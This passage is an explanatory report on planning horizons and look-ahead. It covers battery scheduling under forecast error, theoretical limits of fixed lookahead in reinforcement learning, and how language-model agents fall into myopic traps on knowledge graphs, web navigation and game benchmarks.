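de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, studied this with artificial prices, some of them modelled on the Estonian market. Each experiment covered two weeks. Every three hours, the planner received a new 72-hour forecast and worked out the most profitable schedule for a fixed window, then followed it until the next forecast. The researchers combined nine price series, five levels of forecast error and six batteries, and tried 45 window lengths for each combination. Forecast errors grew with distance into the future.

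With perfect forecasts, revenue rises as the window gets longer and then levels off. The researchers call this point the effective planning horizon, which differs from Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan's effective horizon. With uncertain forecasts, revenue usually peaks and then falls, so the best window can be shorter. The table shows the best window, in hours, for the price series closest to the day-ahead market, where traders buy and sell power for the following day.

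| Battery | Near-perfect forecasts | Errors typical of day-ahead forecasts | Largest errors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour lithium-ion | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 4-hour lithium-ion | 26 | 19 | 5 |
| 8-hour flow battery | 28 | 10 | 5 |
| 24-hour storage, such as hydrogen | 28 | 15 | 6 |

The largest errors are similar to those in the market for balancing reserves, which grid operators use to correct sudden shortages and surpluses. The 8-hour battery takes 8 hours to empty at full power, but about 10 hours to fill because it loses 22 per cent of the energy it buys. A 10-hour look-ahead window is too short to cover a full cycle, but with ordinary forecasts it earned more than any longer window. The 1-hour battery can fill and empty in about two hours, so distant prices matter less to it.

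The exact best window lengths are less reliable than the general trend, which also appeared in comparisons with real market data. Revenue was often nearly the same over a wide range of windows, so a small difference in revenue could move the best length by many hours. For a 6-hour battery, the best window was 9 hours with typical errors and 11 hours with errors three times as large.

### Perfect predictions with the wrong end value

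A fixed look-ahead can fail even when every prediction inside it is correct. Merlis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Lookahead Information Via Adaptive Batching*, studies agents that see what will happen over the next few steps instead of only the probabilities, much as a driver with live traffic reports does. The agent sees the result of every sequence of actions within its window, so it only has to estimate the value of what lies beyond.

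In one of Merlis's examples, the agent can see 10 steps ahead and must act for 11. Its first action leads either to a line or to a tree. The line has no real choices and ends in a guaranteed reward of 1/32. The tree splits in two at every step and has 1,024 possible endings. Each ending gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/1,024 and otherwise nothing. All rewards come on the eleventh step, so the agent can't see them at the start.

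An agent that uses expected reward as the end value, which is the obvious choice, assigns 1/32 to the line and 1/1,024 to each ending of the tree. It therefore chooses the line and earns about 0.031, even if it plans again after every step. The tree is worth about 20 times as much, because at its root the agent would see all 1,024 results and could walk to one that pays. The probability that at least one pays is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,024, or about 0.632.

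Each end value is a correct average for its own state, but the agent would see which endings of the tree pay before choosing one, so the tree's worth depends on how many endings it can choose from. Merlis proves that no method can avoid this problem if it values a final state only by that state's own rewards and the time step. If the method values the certain reward more highly, it fails on the example above. If it values the lottery more highly, it fails when the lottery is at the end of the line and the certain rewards are in the tree. If it values them equally, a small bonus for choosing the line makes it choose the line. In every case, the agent earns at most a sixteenth of what it could.

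A replanning agent would act optimally in all three versions if it assigned a value of 1 to the tree's endings and 0 to the line's, so replanning itself does not cause the poor choices. But these values depend on the layout of the whole problem, and Merlis conjectures that finding the best end values is NP-hard in general.

Another common approach is to use the information in fixed batches, where the agent looks B steps ahead, carries out the whole plan and then looks again. This method does badly in a second example, which has no line and only one step of waiting before the tree. With batches of 10, the agent sees no rewards at first, so it reaches the last level of the tree without knowing them and then has only two endings to choose from. With the best batch length, 6, the agent can still reach 32 endings when it first sees the rewards. It earns 0.031, against 0.632 for an agent that looks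 when it reaches the root.

Merlis's remedy is to let the length of each batch depend on the state and the time. In both examples, the agent uses a batch of one step to reach the root and then a batch of 10 to choose an ending. The best lengths come from a version of the Bellman equation:

V(s, t) = the largest, over batch lengths B, of E[best total of the next B rewards + V(state reached, t + B)]

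Here t is the time step. The expectation is over what the agent might see when the batch begins, and the agent chooses the best total after seeing it. This gives the root of the tree its correct value of 0.632, because the calculation includes the choice among all 1,024 endings. The equation works backwards from the last step, so a program can solve it efficiently by sampling possible outcomes.

With adaptive batches, the agent ignores new information that appears during a batch, so a policy that used every observation immediately could do better. However, finding the best such policy is NP-hard in general, even with only two steps of look-ahead information.

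## Language-model agents: step-by-step choice against look-ahead

An agent built on a language model also has to predict the results of its actions. It reads a description of its situation, writes some reasoning, takes an action such as opening a web page, and reads the result. ReAct, a common design, repeats this cycle until the task is finished. The agent usually chooses only one action per cycle, however long its reasoning is.

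*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) models step-by-step choice as greedy. Each available action gets a local score, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. This score replaces the immediate reward, which in most such tasks is zero until the agent finishes.

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) similarly describes chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, as a greedy search guided by an unknown heuristic that the model acquired in training. This heuristic may already include a guess about the future, which would make the agent less short-sighted than a rule that uses only the next reward.

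### Questions on a knowledge graph

Wang and colleagues tested their account on a knowledge graph, a database that connects people, films, towns and other items with labelled links. The agent starts at an item named in a question and follows links to the answer. For example, answering "What is the population of the town where this film's director was born?" takes three links: director, place of birth and population.

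Most questions in one dataset, WebQSP, need one or two links, while those in CWQ typically need two to four. For each question, the researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that was certain to contain a path to the answer. The agent could see every available link and where it led, so missing information could not explain a failure. The researchers kept the language model (LLaMA 3.1 8B), the agent's design and the score the same, and changed only the method of choosing links:

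- Single-step choice takes the link with the highest score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores, extends each by one link, and again keeps the best eight. The agent follows the first link of the best path.
- Look-ahead adds each link's score to the best score available one step later, and takes the link with the highest sum. This is two-step look-ahead, with scores in place of rewards.

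The accuracy of single-step choice fell quickly as the required path grew longer. Beam search helped only a little, and its benefit soon faded. Look-ahead was more accurate on long paths, and its accuracy fell more slowly.

### Myopic traps

Wang and colleagues define a myopic trap as a first link that has one of the highest local scores but leaves the agent much worse off than another link would, for example by making the answer unreachable or much further away. They identified the traps from the graph, without running any agent, and made sure that each question also had a first link that led to the answer.

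Suppose that in the film question, the "filming location" link scores 0.8 and the "director" link scores 0.6. "Filming location" scores well because the question is about a town, but it leads to the wrong town. A single-step agent follows it because it has the higher score, and is trapped if there is no way back to the director.

The table gives averages over CWQ, WebQSP and a third dataset, GrailQA, which has more varied questions. An error is the first step that lies on none of the shortest paths to the answer. The last column is for FLARE, a planner that Wang and colleagues designed.

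| What the agent did | Single step | Beam search | Look-ahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search fell into more traps than single-step choice because it ranks whole paths by the same local scores, so a high score on the first step still counts in a path's favour later. It still answered more questions correctly, perhaps because it recovered from errors twice as often.

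Wang and colleagues also forced the agent's first move. All the methods did about equally well when the agent had to start with a correct link, and all failed when it had to start with a trap, so most of the difference between the methods comes from the first choice.

The trap rates probably cover only questions that contain a trap, so they don't show how common traps are. On WebQSP, beam search took a trap first 69.9 per cent of the time, but it answered at least 77 per cent of questions correctly with every model tested. If a trap always leads to failure, these figures can't both describe the same questions.

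### How FLARE works

FLARE uses Monte Carlo tree search, as POMCP does for hidden-state puzzles. At each decision, it works as follows:

1. The language model proposes up to eight links to consider from the current item, and does the same for each new item that the search expands.
2. The planner runs 16 simulations, each up to three links deep. Within the tree, it chooses links by nearly the same formula as POMCP.
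3. The language model compares several simulated paths and scores each path as a whole. If a path closely resembles one of up to 200 stored paths, the planner reuses the stored score.
4. The planner uses each path's score to update the average score of every link on it.
5. The agent follows the first link with the highest average, and then plans again from the new item.

With eight links at every item there are 512 three-link paths, so 16 simulations cover at most about 3 per cent of them.

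Wang and colleagues tested the methods with four language models and two existing agent designs for knowledge graphs. The table shows the average percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Dataset | Single step | Beam search | Look-ahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 59.8 | 63.3 | 66.5 | 71.8 |
| WebQSP | 78.2 | 81.8 | 84.7 | 89.9 |
| GrailQA | 76.5 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 87.8 |

LLaMA 3.1 8B using FLARE outscored the much larger GPT-4o using single-step choice in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, LLaMA scored 58.1 and GPT-4o scored 58.2.

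With the 8B model, FLARE used an average of about 21,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). Without the limit of eight proposed links, it needed about 61,000 tokens to reach the same accuracy. Without the stored paths, it used 34,000. Single-step choice used by far the fewest tokens, but a larger token budget barely improved it. Beam search and look-ahead improved at first as the budget grew, then levelled off well below FLARE.

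Wang and colleagues reviewed 50 failed attempts for each method on each dataset. Under single-step choice and beam search, most failures began with an attractive but wrong early link. Under FLARE, the agent more often looped or stopped before reaching the answer.

They also tested FLARE on ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent controls through text commands, where some plausible actions make the task impossible to finish. With GPT-4o mini, a ReAct agent completed 61.3 per cent of tasks. Adding beam search raised this to 66.7 per cent, and adding a tree search that carried out its whole plan raised it to 73.5 per cent. FLARE, which replans after every action, reached 77.8 per cent.

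A policy trained with reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4 per cent without explicit search. The gap is less than one of the 200 tasks tested. Wang and colleagues describe such training as planning done in advance, much as the policy network in RockSample learned from earlier searches.

### What the propositions prove

Wang and colleagues also prove that single-step choice and beam search can be arbitrarily bad. If action a has a higher local score than action b, one can design a task in which a leads to nothing and b leads to a reward of M one step later. The greedy agent earns 0 and the best plan earns M, however large M is.

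The proof for beam search adds more decoys. If the search keeps eight paths, the task has nine worthless actions that score 1 and one good action that scores 0, so the search drops the good action after the first step. A wider beam would not help in this task, because a search that kept all ten paths would still choose one with the highest score.

The third proposition is that "one-step lookahead" earns the full M in the first task. This method adds the reward for the action to the reward for the next step, so it counts as two-step look-ahead in this report. Under a one-step rule, both actions would have a reward of 0.

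Deeper look-ahead has a worst case too. Wang and colleagues build tasks with H decisions in which a k-step planner loses at least

Rmax × (H − 1)/(k + 1), with the fraction rounded down

where Rmax is the largest single reward. In these tasks each reward arrives one step beyond the planner's view, and the local score breaks every tie the wrong way. With 30 decisions, a three-step planner misses seven rewards and a nine-step planner misses two.

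All of these proofs allow the local score to be unrelated to what an action leads to. They show that an agent with a bad enough score can fail completely, but they cannot show how bad a language model's scores are.

### Depth or a better score

The look-ahead planner in the third proposition has two advantages over the greedy agent. It looks one step further ahead, and it uses true rewards where the greedy agent uses only the score. To separate these advantages, suppose that the score is 1 for a and 0 for every other action, and that an agent breaks ties at random. The table shows each kind of agent's average reward.

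| Steps of look-ahead | Using the score | Using true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | M/2 |
| 2 | 0 | M |

Looking further ahead doesn't help the agent if it uses the misleading score. If it uses true rewards without the extra step, its options tie, so it chooses correctly only half the time. To earn M reliably, it needs both true rewards and the extra step. But a score that reflected the whole future would let the agent choose b without looking ahead, just as a perfect value estimate does in the Bellman equation.

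Adding a second step of look-ahead, with the same score as single-step choice, raised accuracy by 6.7 points on CWQ, 6.5 on WebQSP and 5.1 on GrailQA, about half of FLARE's total gain on each dataset. The other half came from a planner that searched deeper, averaged over many simulations and judged whole paths instead of single links. Wang and colleagues did not test these three changes separately.

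In the film question, a better judge can replace deeper look-ahead. Suppose "population" scores 0.9 from the filming location, for a total of 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, and "place of birth" scores 0.9 from the director, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. Two-step look-ahead still chooses the filming location, which is the wrong path. With a third step, the director's path gains another 0.9 for the town's population, and that path wins with a total of 2.4. But a judge that read each two-link path as a whole could reject the filming-location path without the third step, because that path never mentions a director.

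*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) had already compared tree search with simpler methods, such as generating several complete plans and picking the best. It found that the usefulness of tree search depends on the discriminator, the model that scores the plans. With a poor discriminator, a wider search also finds more bad plans that score well, as happens when a planner uses an inaccurate model of its environment.

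### Models that reason before acting

The knowledge-graph experiments used LLaMA 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, all from 2024. None is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write long reasoning before it answers. A reasoning model can consider an action, think through its consequences, and reject it before acting. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes this as search that has moved inside the model.

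An agent that chooses one step at a time can also search, in principle. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that training can teach a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to search a hidden tree one move at a time. The network learns when to explore, how to avoid repeats and when to turn back.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) give the clearest evidence that newer models can plan. They wrote 360 new tasks in eight areas, such as stacking blocks and delivering parcels, and gave each model the complete rules but no tools. A program checked every plan.

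| Planner | Tasks solved out of 360 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 205 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planning program) | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 |

Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains its jump over GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. Some valid plans had more than 200 steps. When the researchers replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. It was weaker on Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push can make the goal unreachable. It solved 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The language models also used far more computing power than the conventional programs, which usually finished within seconds on a single processor core.

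### When the model must guess what comes next

Newer models do much worse when they cannot work out where their actions lead. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) asked models to get from one Wikipedia page to another by clicking links, with at most 30 clicks. At each page, the model saw the titles of up to 50 links but had to guess which links the next pages would contain.

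| Model | Shortest path of 3–4 links | 5–6 links | 7–8 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0% | 69.8% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 60.0% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.0% | 56.7% | 16.0% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 84.5% | 39.3% | 7.0% |

Gemini 3.1 won 96 per cent of games on short paths but 29 per cent on the longest ones. If it had lost the same share of games at each link, it would have won about 92 per cent on the longest paths, so each choice on a long path must also be harder.

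The models thought ahead, often moving first to a broad page such as "France" and naming pages they expected to find later. Their main weakness was recovery. In 86 per cent of the hardest games, Gemini 3 returned to a page it had already visited. It won only 10 per cent of those games, but all of the rest.

Training a model to make better one-step choices helped mostly on short paths. Ziomek and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, by rewarding it for picking the link closest to the target. A model that always picked such a link would win every game. After training, its success rate rose from 22.5 to 67.5 per cent on the easiest games and from 1.3 to 4.6 per cent on the middle group, but stayed at zero on the hardest.

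### Look-ahead that does not change the choice

A model may also write out a long look-ahead and then not use it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied language models playing four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. They turned each model's written reasoning into a tree of the moves it had considered, then tested which rule best predicted its actual move.

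For all 13 models in this analysis, the best rule scored the board immediately after the model's own move and ignored everything deeper in the tree. The scoring formula counted patterns such as three in a row, so it included a rough estimate of the future. Models that considered more first moves won more often, while looking deeper made no significant difference after controlling for the number of first moves.

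Chen and colleagues then edited the reasoning of three models and let them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32 to 60 per cent of turns. Restoring only the passages about that move and its immediate consequences cut this share to between 2.5 and 4.5 per cent. Restoring the deeper passages as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

The study covers one game and only models whose full reasoning is public, which excludes GPT-5 and Claude. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring distant positions may be sensible if a model's predictions become unreliable further ahead.

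*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related gap in open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning led to better judgments of whether an action is possible and what it would change, but barely improved judgments of whether a goal can still be reached, which an agent needs to know to avoid a trap. Giving the models files for recording visited states and dead ends did not close the gap.

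### Exploration, execution and undoing mistakes

Agents also have trouble gathering information before they have a use for it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps in an environment with no task, counted how many important places, objects and states they found, and reported that current models explored poorly. Shallow or repetitive exploration could even lower their success on later tasks, because the notes they had collected were incomplete or misleading.

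*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) separates high-level planning from carrying out each step and from replanning after a problem. Carrying out the steps was the main bottleneck for web agents, so a deeper search over plans would not fix most of their failures.

As of late 2026, agents often complete software tasks that would take an experienced programmer a whole day. The newest models in the studies above are older than GPT-6 Astra, which won at NetHack, so their scores probably understate what current agents can do. Step-by-step choice is also less risky in software, because an agent can run the tests after each change and restore the previous version if something breaks. A wrong first step therefore wastes some time but seldom makes the goal unreachable.
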